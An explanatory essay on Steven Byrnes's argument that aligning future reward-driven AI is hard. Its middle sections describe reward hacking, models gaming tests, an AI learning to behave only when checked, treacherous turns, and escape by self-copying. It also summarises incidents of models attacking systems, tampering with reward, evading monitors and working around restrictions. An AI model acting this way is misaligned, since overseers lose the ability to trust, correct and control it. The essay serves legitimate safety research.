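# Steven Byrnes's 2025 argument that technical alignment is hard

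## The post, the kind of AI it is about, and the probabilities stated

Steven Byrnes published the essay *Foom & Doom 2: Technical alignment is hard* on 23 June 2025 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where researchers discuss the risks of AI. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. The technical part is working out what code to write, as opposed to who should control the AI and for what purpose. Byrnes argues that, unless somebody comes up with a new conceptual idea, a coming type of AI will scheme against people and be indifferent to whether they live or die. The essay is the second of two. The first, *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), deals with "foom", slang for a sudden leap from unimpressive AI to AI far beyond human ability. "Doom" in the titles refers to the human extinction that might follow such a leap.

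Byrnes trained as a physicist. According to the introduction to Liron Shapira's interview with him, *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment* (2025), he did a doctorate at Berkeley on solar cells and laser physics, then postdoctoral work at Harvard, and spent six years at Draper, an applied physics laboratory. He has worked on AI safety full time since 2021 and is now at the Astera Institute. He taught himself neuroscience after hearing the brain theorist Jeff Hawkins claim, around 2019, that the whole cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm. Nobody in AI safety seemed to be asking what would follow if Hawkins was right.

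### Language models, reinforcement learning and brain-like AGI

A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of human writing. A model with no other training only continues the text it is given. In Byrnes's example, such a model may follow the prompt "What's the largest island in Indonesia?" with more trivia questions, because the prompt looks like part of a quiz sheet.

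Companies then adjust the model by reinforcement learning (RL), which makes actions more likely when they lead to higher reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the LLM shifts towards outputs that the second model scores highly. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses tasks where a computer can check success, such as writing code that passes a set of tests.

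The reward function is the rule that assigns reward, and it scores what has already happened. To plan ahead, an agent also needs to score things it has not yet done, so it uses a value function, a learned estimate of future reward. The agent corrects this estimate after each action based on the result, so the value function gradually approximates the reward function. The two can still differ on plans unlike anything the agent has tried. Byrnes gave Shapira the example of cocaine, which would score highly on the brain's reward function. But a person who fears addiction judges in advance that taking it is a bad plan and never does, so nothing ever corrects the estimate.

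Byrnes uses "brain-like AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean an AI, not yet invented, that would work by the same learning principles as the human brain. One of his tests for AGI is whether it could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. He does not mean a copy of a particular person's brain or a simulation of spiking neurons, and such an AI need not have human drives. He classes it as "actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning". "Model-based" means that the agent learns a model of the world and uses it to predict what an action would lead to. "Actor-critic" means that one part, the actor, proposes a plan, such as opening the window, and another part, the critic or value function, judges whether the plan is good.

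According to Byrnes, the brain's actor is roughly the cortex and its critic is roughly the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain. The hypothalamus and brainstem supply the reward that corrects the critic. He compares the critic to a teaching assistant who grades homework and the brainstem to a professor who occasionally corrects a grade. This correction never stops, whereas developers typically finish training an LLM before they release it.

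Byrnes thinks the existing AI most similar to brain-like AGI, for safety purposes, is MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and Atari games by trial and error. MuZero differs from brain-like AGI in many ways, but unlike LLMs, it learned without human examples, and Byrnes attributes most of the danger to that difference.

### What the second post takes from the first

The post takes several premises from *Foom & Doom 1*. Most of his readers disagree with the premise that LLMs will never scale to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially all domains. "Not soon, not ever", Byrnes writes, whatever further training or surrounding software companies add. He asserts this there without arguing for it, but grants that he could be wrong and encourages others to plan for that case. By February 2026, in Liron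 Shapira's *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), he had stopped saying that LLMs would "plateau", reasoning that chess engines have not plateaued either, yet nobody expects one to run a company. He still claimed that LLMs will never match a brain on some dimensions, but conceded that their abilities by then would have surprised him if he had been forced to guess earlier. His case for danger does not rest wholly on this premise, since he thinks LLMs could reach ASI only through changes that would introduce the same danger.

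Byrnes expects the right method to come from a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that researchers have yet to find, rather than from LLMs. He cites the human brain as proof that such a core exists. The brain's design fits in a rather small genome, and the same design took humans from the savannah to farming, computers and rockets. To explain why nobody has found the core despite the money at stake, he says that simple ideas sometimes arrive late, and gives wheels on suitcases as an example.

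Byrnes's estimates follow from this picture of AI, and he says they are guesses. Training a human-level AI from scratch might take about one consumer gaming graphics card. He puts the computation at a thousandth of what developers used to train LLMs in 2022, or about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations, given that GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵. He expects the new method to need 0–30 person-years of research to get from "seemingly irrelevant" to ASI, compared with the millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario built on LLMs. In calendar time he expects this to take 0–2 years, and at the low end a single training run might go from one to the other within a week. He expects the new method to arrive in "probably 5–25 years", which from mid-2025 means 2030 to 2050, and adds that nobody knows.

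Byrnes expects so short a gap because LLMs pick up human knowledge quickly from text and then have trouble going beyond it, whereas a brain-like AI would have to work its way up from nothing. By the time it could impress people, most of the work would be done. He argues that progress would be slow after that only if something specific held it back, and he cannot see what would.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, named efficiency as a candidate in a comment under the first post. He argues that before anyone has the full method, somebody will run a version perhaps a thousand times less efficient than the brain on a huge cluster of chips, probably combined with LLMs. He expects such a system to be automating large parts of AI research more than a year before a gaming card is enough. He also reads the history of Go differently, estimating from the record of DeepMind's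 Go programs that going from skilled human level to strongly superhuman takes 30 to 300 times more computation.

Whether a 300-fold increase in hardware is a lot depends on the starting point. A small company could obtain 300 gaming cards if the first working version ran on one, but if it needed the largest cluster in the world, nobody could assemble 300 times as much hardware for years. The disagreement about speed therefore depends largely on how efficient that first version will be, which neither of them can measure because the method does not exist.

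### Three positions

Byrnes mainly addresses researchers who see LLMs as on a continuous path to ASI, a group he estimates at more than 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance. He had described Greenblatt as thinking that the step from MuZero to LLMs was "continuous" because both are machine learning. Greenblatt replied that this paraphrase was inaccurate. He said the two can differ a great deal from an alignment perspective, but that many or most of the techniques he works on would carry over, including RLHF, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and control (ways to get safe work out of a model one does not trust). If something like MuZero comes back, Greenblatt expects developers to build it partly out of LLMs, and he expects a less capable version to come before the dangerous one, which would make experience with today's models quite useful.

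Byrnes agrees with these researchers about current AI. He says Claude generally seems nice, and he finds it implausible that it is pretending. He is pessimistic about the next type of AI, whose behaviour would come from a reward function rather than from human text. He says nobody knows how to write a reward function that would not lead the AI to try to kill everyone. But he treats this as an open research problem that may have a solution, and he is working on it.

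Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned of extinction by AI for about two decades, is even more pessimistic. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) argues that developers "grow" modern AI rather than design it, so they cannot choose its goals or check which goals it has. The persistence that lets an AI finish long and difficult tasks would also lead it to treat human interference, including an attempt to switch it off, as an obstacle. With ASI, developers would also have to get many things right at the first critical attempt. This argument does not require a new type of AI. MIRI's researchers expect human extinction if anyone builds ASI with "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". They have little hope that research will solve the problem in time, so they want governments to halt development.

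### The probabilities

P(doom) usually means the probability that AI causes human extinction. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes calls the belief that "P(doom) ≲ 50%" (about 50% or less) "bizarrely over-optimistic", but gives no estimate of his own. In his February 2026 follow-up, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he adds the condition "assuming progress continues" to the definition. He also divides people worried about AI into two camps. The larger, less pessimistic camp, which he loosely associates with the effective altruism movement and Anthropic's employees, puts P(doom) at 5%–50%. He counts himself in the other camp, whose members tend to find a 50% chance of survival "deliriously over-optimistic".

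When Shapira asked Byrnes for a probability in an August 2025 interview, he answered "I don't know, 90% or something". He said that he had more or less made the number up, and that he meant AI in his lifetime, not LLMs next year. In a second interview six months later, he again said 90% if he had to pick. He dislikes the question because he thinks the number's role as a sign of group membership has outgrown its use in making decisions.

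MIRI puts the figure for its research leadership at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response in the near term. Yudkowsky did not give that number for himself. At the low end, a commenter under *Foom & Doom 2* gives a figure of about 10%. The commenter shares much of Byrnes's view, including the expectation that a new architecture will matter more than LLMs.

These figures rest on different assumptions. MIRI's is conditional on governments doing little, Byrnes's spoken 90% covers his lifetime and allows for whatever governments may do in it, and the February definition is conditional on progress continuing. P(doom) is therefore a poor guide to what a person thinks about alignment. Byrnes and MIRI give nearly the same number although they disagree about how hard the technical problem is, and the commenter's figure is a ninth of Byrnes's although their views of the technology are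 similar.

### From a hard problem to a high probability

Byrnes thinks the difficulty of alignment drives much of the disagreement, in more than one way. If alignment is hard, developers cannot simply give an AI the goal they want, and have to compromise between what they want and what they know how to instil. Even that compromise will probably carry a high "alignment tax", the extra time, extra money or lost performance involved in making an AI safe, and developers who skip the safety work get ahead of those who do it. Someone also has to invent new methods just to avoid an AI that plots a violent takeover.

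These assumptions also underlie arguments that appear to be about something else, often without being stated. Nate Soares of MIRI has argued that ruin is likely because there are many separate routes to it, any one of which would be enough. Byrnes replies that a number of those routes lead to ruin only if alignment is hard, so they are less separate than they look. In a made-up example, five routes each have a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe. If they are independent, the chance of escaping all five is 0.7⁵, or 17%, so the chance of catastrophe is 83%. But suppose the routes are open only if alignment is hard, which has a 50% chance of being true, and each then has an independent 60% chance of ending in catastrophe. Each route's overall chance is still 30%, but the total chance of catastrophe falls to 49%, and adding more routes of this kind cannot raise it above 50%.

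Byrnes believes that alignment is hard, so the correction does not make him more hopeful. He found the same hidden assumption in one of his own earlier essays. The correction also helped him understand his opponents. Much of what LLM-focused researchers write begins to make sense to him when he imagines a much smarter Claude that would look after a person's long-term interests because it was instructed to.

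Byrnes calls a technical plan "necessary but not sufficient", because developers would also have to carry it out correctly, and some other group could still build a misaligned ASI later. The first, well-behaved AI would have to help prevent that, possibly through a pivotal act, the field's term for a drastic one-time step such as disabling every rival project. Byrnes tentatively thinks such an act may be less bad than the alternatives.

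### Could governments stop it?

He leans that way partly because he expects little from regulation. If a few chips are enough to train an ASI, tens of thousands of actors around the world could do it once the method is known. The work leading up to it consists of researchers experimenting with small models and posting the results online, and he thinks a ban on that is too unlikely to be worth discussing.

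The commenter with the 10% estimate objected that Byrnes combines an AI more powerful than anyone can now imagine with a world limited to today's policies. The commenter thought this would be realistic if ASI arrived very suddenly and nobody had grown more worried in the meantime. But if gradual progress or public campaigning made people take the danger seriously, the commenter expected governments to be willing to do far more than they are now. In that case, the commenter would be "reasonably optimistic" about regulating even an ASI that needs little computing power, probably without mass surveillance.

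Byrnes answered with precedents. Gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, remained legal after COVID. The Soviet Union secretly made biological weapons despite a treaty against them. In a survey he cites, 56% of respondents agreed that "humanity is doomed" by climate change, yet carbon taxes remain deeply unpopular in the United States. He also wrote that if an audience in 2003 had been told that AI would one day pass the Turing test and doctoral-level exams, they would have assumed that such a world would be open to drastic measures. AI has now done both, he wrote, but selling a sandwich is still regulated more than training the most powerful AI.

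The commenter objected that a few failures do not establish a failure rate, that fewer than nine in ten government policies go wrong, and that even a 10% chance of success would justify trying. The last point was hardly in dispute, because Byrnes already favoured raising awareness and slowing development.

His precedents show that alarm alone often fails to produce strict rules. They are weaker evidence of what governments could enforce if they tried, though the commenter, who was still researching the options, named no specific measure that would work against a few chips in a basement. The prospects for enforcement therefore depend heavily on the estimate that one gaming card would be enough. If Greenblatt is right that the first dangerous version will need a very large cluster, then for a year or more governments would have only a small number of buildings to watch.

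## Imitation or reward: where an AI's abilities come from

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes bases his case for expecting scheming on where an AI's competence comes from. If an AI's output turns out to be one step in a skilful plan, something must explain why the AI chose it, because random outputs would almost never achieve anything impressive. Byrnes says that for today's LLMs, the explanation is "99%" that a human would output the same thing in a similar situation. For a brain-like AGI, he says, it would be 99% that the output is part of a plan the AI wants to carry out, and that the AI wants this because of its past and present rewards. He thinks this difference determines whether good behaviour is a reason to trust an AI.

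### How prediction becomes behaviour

In pretraining, an LLM learns that the next letter in some passage is "a", so it outputs "a" in that context. Byrnes calls this the "magical transmutation" of observations into behaviour, and says that brains cannot do it. When a person predicts what a friend is about to say, the brain predicts incoming sound. To say the same words, it has to send commands to the muscles of the throat and mouth, and no simple rule converts the predicted sounds into those commands.

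According to Byrnes, people copy each other because they want to, and that desire ultimately comes from reward. A teenager may take up skateboarding because someone they admire does it, or avoid it because someone they despise does. A pretrained LLM imitates text without any such desire.

One commenter doubted that reward is always involved, since infants seem to absorb some things from the people around them, such as the idea that objects still exist when out of sight, and perhaps absorb kindness in the same way. Byrnes replied by citing a study in which chicks that had never met another animal behaved as if they understood that hidden objects still exist. He also argued that people must be choosing to be kind, because in every culture it has occurred to someone to be mean. The commenter conceded the main point but still thought that culture might shape some social drives.

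### The queue for ice cream

Without this kind of imitation, an AI that watches people only gains information about them. In Byrnes's example, an observer with no social drives watches a man called Ahmed stand in a queue, and learns that Ahmed wants ice cream, that he gets it after a few minutes and that nobody minds. This is useful if the observer already likes ice cream, but it doesn't create a new desire to queue or a wish for Ahmed to be happy. Knowing what Ahmed thinks and feels doesn't create them either, since hunters and soldiers also work out what their targets are thinking.

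Most people react to Ahmed with some sympathy or scorn as well, because they have an innate drive to fit in and follow norms. Byrnes thinks this misleads them into seeing indifference as an anomaly, when any agent would be indifferent unless its reward function made it otherwise. The fact that cooperation usually benefits an agent wouldn't help either, because an agent that cooperates for that reason in 95% of situations has no reason to cooperate in the other 5%.

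Byrnes concludes that if a brain-like AGI seemed nice, it would almost certainly be scheming, meaning behaving well to hide goals its developers would reject. He understands why people find this hard to believe, since in their experience kindness is rarely a cover for anything. He agrees that they can conclude the same about an LLM that learned its kindness from human text.

The queue example supports the claim that concern for others does not come from observation alone. Byrnes's conclusion that an indifferent AI would scheme also depends on the AI having goals that people might obstruct. He argues that almost any goal is enough, because an AI could usually pursue it better by secretly sending a copy of itself onto the internet to gather resources and power.

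### The pie charts and the exchange rate

Byrnes uses three pie charts to show what training does to an LLM. Green stands for nice behaviour that stays nice, red for nice behaviour that lasts only until there is an opportunity for betrayal, and blue for everything else, such as incoherent or grumpy output. After pretraining, the chart has a lot of blue, but much more green than red, because nice behaviour in internet text rarely turns into callous backstabbing.

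RLHF then removes most of the blue. It cannot change the ratio of red to green, because raters can't tell the two apart. If an LLM started with 40% green, 2% red and 58% blue, removing all the blue would leave about 95% green and 5% red. RLVR instead rewards whatever passes the automatic check, and in the third chart red grows at the expense of both other colours.

Byrnes calls the charts oversimplified, and they do not show measurements. He based the third on his general argument and on reports from heavy users that newer "reasoning" models lie and cheat more. He suggests thinking of RLVR as having an "exchange rate" between gains in competence and increases in the ratio of red to green. Developers can surely get a better rate than they did at first, when faulty training tasks let models succeed by cheating. He does not know whether they can gain competence this way without increasing the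 ratio at all.

### Is it really 99%?

Byrnes supports the 99% figure with a "somewhat-made-up" example in which a prompt asks for a difficult mathematical proof. Each stage of training raises the chance of a correct answer, and the size of each rise can be measured in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the chance.

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Gain in bits | Share of total gain |
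|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – | – |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156.1 | 95% |
| RLHF | 1% | 3.3 | 2% |
| RLVR | 30% | 4.9 | 3% |

By this count pretraining supplies 95% of the gain rather than 99%, but the share depends heavily on the starting point. A chance of 10⁻⁵⁰ is roughly the chance of picking ten or eleven particular words in a row at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. A real proof is much longer, so random weights would do far worse, and pretraining's share passes 99% if the starting chance is below about 10⁻²⁴⁸. But much of that gain would come from learning to write sentences at all. If the count instead starts from an imaginary model that writes fluent English and finds the proof once in a billion attempts, pretraining supplies 20 bits, or 71%. Measured in percentage points instead of bits, RLVR supplies 29 of the final 30.

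The number of bits is also a poor guide to a model's motives. Raising the chance of scheming from 1% to 30% would take 4.9 bits, exactly what RLVR contributes in the example. Pretraining could therefore supply nearly all of a model's ability while a small amount of RL changed what the model used it for.

Byrnes also points out that RLHF uses far less computation than pretraining and often includes a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. RLVR uses more computation than RLHF, but he believes most of it goes into generating attempts and relatively little into changing the weights. He warns that the rule of thumb may fail if companies scale up RLVR enough, and that people should then worry more about LLMs scheming.

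### Experiments on what RLVR adds

Byrnes cites measurements for the last step of his example, though he is not sure how far to trust them. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual problems. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If RLVR only makes a model quicker to find answers it could already reach, it should raise pass@k when k is 1 but not when k is large.

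The RLVR models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its RLVR version by about 9% at 128 attempts. In another experiment, first-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during RLVR, while success within 256 attempts fell. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the original models' lead. The researchers read one original model's solutions to 25 problems it rarely got right, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of the problems.

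They also tested distillation, where a small model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, and it did raise success at every number of attempts. This fits Byrnes's account well, since distillation is a form of imitation. They left open whether much more RLVR would change their findings.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a model can gain new abilities even as the total number of problems it can solve falls. In standard RLVR, a model makes about eight attempts at each training problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is practically 1. More training on that problem cannot improve its pass@256, but it narrows the range of answers the model tries, so the model may no longer solve some other problems.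 *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also reports such losses in one family of models.

Chen and colleagues tracked the problems that a model with 7 billion parameters had failed in all 256 attempts. During RLVR, the model became able to solve some of them, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When the researchers trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's level on the harder tests. A method that focuses on such problems raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3% on a 2025 mathematics competition, or three more problems out of thirty. On three other tests, the gain was at most 0.4 points. Failing 256 times also does not prove that a problem was out of reach, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will fail 256 in a row 77% of the time.

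Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, obtained a larger gain. Across five models, their method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. They observed that, under a common form of RLVR, a model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails, because all the attempts get the same score. They therefore gave each model worked solutions to 20 problems near the limit of its ability before applying RL, and repeated the whole process three times. The worked solutions gave the models something to imitate, so reward alone did not produce the gain.

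Evidence from models' internals is also mixed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were negligible early in RL and significant by the end. It also identifies others that RL only strengthened.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests a way to reconcile these findings. RLVR improves skills the model already has, which makes previously inaccessible long chains of reasoning achievable, because the chance of completing a chain falls exponentially with its length. The chance of completing a 1,000-step task is about 10⁻⁴⁶ at 90% reliability per step and 37% at 99.9%. That gain amounts to about 150 bits, nearly as many as pretraining supplies in Byrnes's proof example, yet RL would have added no new kind of step. For long tasks, the distinction between selecting old behaviour and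 building new behaviour therefore matters less than Byrnes's 99% implies.

### Would a human-like base keep an AI nice?

Byrnes's critics accept that RL will matter more, but many of them expect it to preserve what models learn in pretraining. In the comments under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, one person suggested that an LLM could become very good at pursuing goals and still have human-like goals, because it started by imitating humans. Another thought there was a more than 50% chance that "character training", which teaches a model a consistent set of values, would hold up through later learning. This commenter was more nervous about ASI but thought the argument might apply to it too.

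A commenter under *Foom & Doom 2* pointed out that Claude 3.7 visibly engaged in reward hacking, or cheating to get a high score. Anthropic worked on the problem, and Claude 4 did it significantly less. Byrnes answered that developers can fix obvious cheating by ordinary means. He is worried about a treacherous turn, when an AI that has behaved well stops cooperating because it can now succeed against people, and it is too late to correct it. The improvement in Claude is good evidence that developers can reduce cheating that people notice, but much weaker evidence that they can prevent a treacherous turn, which looks like good behaviour until the end.

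In his main reply to the optimists, Byrnes says he knows of only two ways for an AI to achieve very impressive things. One is imitation, and the other is consequentialism, which here means wanting certain outcomes and searching for actions that bring them about. If LLMs keep relying mainly on imitation, he argues, they will never get far beyond human data, so ASI will have to come from another type of AI that uses consequentialism. If somebody does get LLMs far beyond human data, they will do it by giving them the full power of consequentialism. He expects ruthlessness in both cases unless someone invents a way to prevent it.

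A commenter proposed a third way, in which an LLM thinks for a long time, writes excellent and kind answers, and then trains on them. Byrnes expects small mistakes to build up until the model gets worse, but he conceded that if this method did lead to ASI, it might be "good news compared to what I'm expecting". His view that abilities must come from either imitation or reward is therefore a judgement about the methods he knows, and a new method could overturn it.

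### The sealed box

Byrnes thinks imitation will reach a limit. To explain why, he imagines sealing millions of LLMs in a box with a virtual world and opening it after the equivalent of thousands of years. He asks whether they would have invented new sciences and technologies, as humans have since 30,000 BC.

Byrnes thinks LLMs would struggle to build on a whole new field that existed only in their notes, so their weights would have to keep changing. He compares them to a long line of people who have never seen linear algebra and try to invent it, each working for one hour and leaving notes for the next. Nobody would have time to learn the existing ideas well enough to add to them.

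The LLMs would then need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes expects that errors would accumulate if they kept whatever seemed right, so they would have to choose ideas by how well they worked towards some objective. Over the centuries, what the LLMs learned from that objective would outweigh what they had learned from the original human text, and they would lose the niceness that came from that text.

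The commenter who favoured character training replied that developers could continue it throughout, so that its share of the training never shrank to nothing. People also interpret new experiences through the values they already have, which often strengthens those values. This is a serious objection, because the dilution in Byrnes's story depends on nobody adding more human influence. The sealed box rules that out, but a real company could add new examples of good conduct whenever it retrained a model. Byrnes expects pressure in the opposite direction, because he sees a "quadrillion-dollar market" for AI that can work things out entirely by itself.

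### Why not build AGI from LLMs?

Even if LLMs are safer, Byrnes rejects building AGI from them. He doubts that it is possible, and if it is, he expects the LLM-based AGIs to invent the more dangerous type, unless they are wiser and better at coordinating than people. One commenter thought they might well coordinate better, because they could all be as capable as the smartest humans, whereas most people do not understand economics.

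Byrnes considers his remaining reason the most important. He thinks LLMs could become AGI only if RL determined much more of their behaviour and they kept learning indefinitely, and that these changes would remove what makes them safe now. Another commenter agreed that RL would make LLMs less safe but still preferred this route, because developers could study models with most of the dangerous abilities before anyone built one with all of them. The commenter still found the last step frightening.

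### The evidence from 2026

In 2026, AI proofs settled several famous open problems in mathematics, including, in November, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. No human had written these proofs, so the AIs cannot simply have copied them. This is strong evidence that AIs are not limited to existing human knowledge. It is weaker evidence against Byrnes's own claim that LLMs cannot keep building new fields on top of new fields without human help.

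How much of this ability came from RL matters for Byrnes's either/or. Mathematics suits RLVR unusually well, because a computer can check a formal proof. If most of the ability came from RL, LLMs are already moving towards the consequentialism that Byrnes expects to make them ruthless. If most of it came from imitation, then imitation can take an AI much further than he thought. The proofs alone are not enough to tell which it was. A ruthless theorem prover would not trouble him much either, since he is happy for such AIs to play chess and design chips.

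When asked what might change his mind, Byrnes named some results that would confuse him. He would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, used only RLVR and got an AI that was not psychopathic. He would probably be confused if RL made a model's written reasoning unrecognisable in any language but the model still was not psychopathic. He might also be confused if RL produced results that the original model had only a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of reaching, even with clever sampling.

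Anthropic's *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026) bears more directly on whether a human-like base survives RL. Researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus in 80 real training environments where they knew cheating was possible. In simulated tests, the model, "Hacker-Opus", carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. The researchers found no evidence of self-preservation, sabotage of research or attempts to gain reward beyond the current task. RL therefore made the model ruthless within a task despite its pretraining on human text, although the researchers had chosen environments that rewarded cheating.

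*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) defines a reward-seeker as a model that does what it believes the grader rewards, even against its developers' intentions. Such a model may do well in safety tests because it is trying to please the grader, but it has no reason to follow the developers' wishes when no grader is present. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how reward-seeking might develop from harmless shortcuts as a model learns to treat the evaluator as separate from the task.

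Similar behaviour has occurred outside deliberate experiments. In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, described how OpenAI agents in a security test had communicated without permission and broken into another company's systems, apparently to find out how the test was scored. In October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Both cases fit Byrnes's prediction that training for competence would bring more cheating. The AIs broke rules in pursuit of a task or a score, which is different from scheming, where an AI keeps up good behaviour as a cover for a longer-term goal. The OpenAI case comes closer to scheming because the agents coordinated through an unauthorised channel. The lack of clear cases of scheming is only weak evidence that there are none, because a capable schemer would avoid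 doing anything that might end up in such a report.

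## Whether better rewards, judges or supervising AIs would solve the problem

If a brain-like AGI would get its goals from reward, the obvious remedy is to reward the right things, and Byrnes agrees that a solution has to be found there. The reward function is a tiny part of the code but has an enormous influence on the result. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) gives the example of a program that learns to win at Othello, which would learn to lose just as well if someone swapped the signs of its rewards. But Byrnes objects that nobody knows what to write in place of "+1 for winning" when the task is to care about people.

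### The literal genie

In the 2010s, safety researchers worried that AIs would follow the letter of a request but not its intent. They had many examples from early game-playing programs, such as PlayFun, which paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing.

Chatbots have made people less worried that an AI will take its instructions too literally. Matthew Barnett, whom Byrnes quotes, argued that GPT-4 generally does what he intends rather than what he literally asks, and that conveying human values to an AI is therefore easier than MIRI's researchers had suggested. Byrnes largely accepts this for LLMs, which pick up common sense from human text. But programmers would write a brain-like AGI's reward function in Python or a similar language, and the AI's desires would form around whatever that code rewards, so it might understand what the programmers meant and have no reason to care.

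Asking for a less devious AI doesn't help much. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Byrnes argues that developers want solutions they would not have come up with, and that there is no principled line between a clever way of meeting a specification and a loophole in it.

### When the reward is wrong, and when the AI departs from it

Specification gaming happens when the reward itself is wrong. A coding AI rewarded for passing tests may replace them with a line that always reports success. In goal misgeneralization, the value function, which is the AI's learned estimate of future reward, departs from the reward function, as it does in a person who avoids cocaine for fear of addiction. Byrnes notes in *Reward Function Design* (2025) that people sometimes go further and in effect edit their own reward function, as when an opioid addict takes naltrexone, which blocks the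 effect of opioids. This is admirable in a person, but if an AI did the same, a programmer would find it hard to predict what goals it would end up with.

Byrnes thinks LLM researchers worry about misgeneralization in too many situations, because they picture an AI that finishes training before its release. A brain-like AGI would keep learning, so the reward would correct each mistaken estimate as soon as the AI acted on it. He makes exceptions for experiences the AI deliberately avoids, which give it no chance to be corrected, and for irreversible actions, such as building a new AGI or permanently changing its own reward function, where the correction comes too late. These exceptions include many of the actions an AI would take to escape control, so continuous learning gives less protection than it seems to.

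### Training a judge instead of writing rules

In RLHF, the reward comes from a classifier trained on people's ratings instead of from hand-written code. To explain why this would not work for a brain-like AGI, Byrnes looks at what the method does to an LLM. Its usual objective is to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the model in training and π₀ is the pretrained model. The KL divergence measures how far π's output probabilities have moved from those of π₀, and β sets the price of moving. The best possible π multiplies each output's original probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

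Suppose β is 1 and one answer scores 5 points more than each of the others. Its odds rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, which takes it from a 1% chance to 60%. But an answer that starts with a chance of 10⁻⁵⁰, Byrnes's figure for a model with random weights producing a proof, needs a lead of about 115 points to reach an even chance. RLHF, which Byrnes calls a "gentle thumb on the scale", therefore mostly selects among things the model can already do.

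A brain-like AGI has no pretrained behaviour worth staying close to, because RL has to build all its abilities. A penalty strong enough to keep it near its starting point would leave it "writhing around". Without the penalty, RL would search for whatever behaviour the classifier scores highest, including behaviour unlike any of its training examples, where the scores are unreliable.

The same thing happens to LLMs when developers optimise too hard against the classifier, but the result is harmless nonsense such as "bean bean bean". Byrnes argues that a brain-like AGI would not fail so harmlessly. The RL in RLHF does little to make an LLM more capable, he says, whereas human brains use RL to carry out plans nobody has tried before, such as a moon landing or a palace coup, and succeed the first time. An AI with such a powerful algorithm would pursue a badly chosen goal competently. He thinks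 that optimising only mildly, which stops RLHF from making an LLM dumber, would prevent a brain-like AGI from getting smarter.

### "Don't cheat" and "don't get caught"

Byrnes has a more general objection that also covers hand-written rewards. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he calls a reward function "behaviourist" if it depends only on an AI's visible actions and the state of the world. Nearly all existing reward functions are behaviourist, including those that count points in a game or score a chatbot's text. Such a function penalises an AI for lying only when the AI gets caught.

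Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI gains 10 points of reward by cheating and loses 100 if detected. If developers detect 5% of cheating, an AI that cheats gains 5 points on average, and RL favours cheating. If they detect 20%, it loses 10 points on average, and RL favours honesty. The break-even point is 10%. But it also matters whether the AI can tell when it is being checked. Suppose developers reach 20% by checking one occasion in five thoroughly and never checking the others. An AI that can't tell which occasions are checked does best to be honest every time, but one that can does best to cheat on the other four and gain 10 points each time. Reward therefore consistently favours not getting caught, and favours honesty only where cheating is likely enough to be detected.

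Byrnes argues that an AI could learn to "follow the rules unless nobody is looking", even though "follow the rules" is simpler and so might seem the more likely result. He says RL already teaches programs this kind of exception. For example, a program trained to play Pac-Man learns to avoid the ghosts except when they turn blue.

Developers can also set honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave. Byrnes supports using them as a check but does not expect them to change what the AI wants. The AI would be like a prisoner who has learned from punishment which escape attempts fail, but who will still leave if a riot kills the guards and the front door is open. Penalizing the AI after a treacherous turn teaches it nothing useful, because the developers have already lost control of it.

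A commenter objected that supervisors only have to be good enough that the AI cannot systematically exploit their mistakes, and complained that Byrnes gives the hostile AI perfect abilities and the helpful AIs all the flaws. Byrnes conceded that AI assistants might keep an AI of similar power from sliding far into deception, and he revised the post. He still thinks the supervised AI would want to escape if it were sure of success. He compares it to a child who enjoys climbing and says he would like to go to space. It is easy to stop the child from going but hard to stop him from wanting to.

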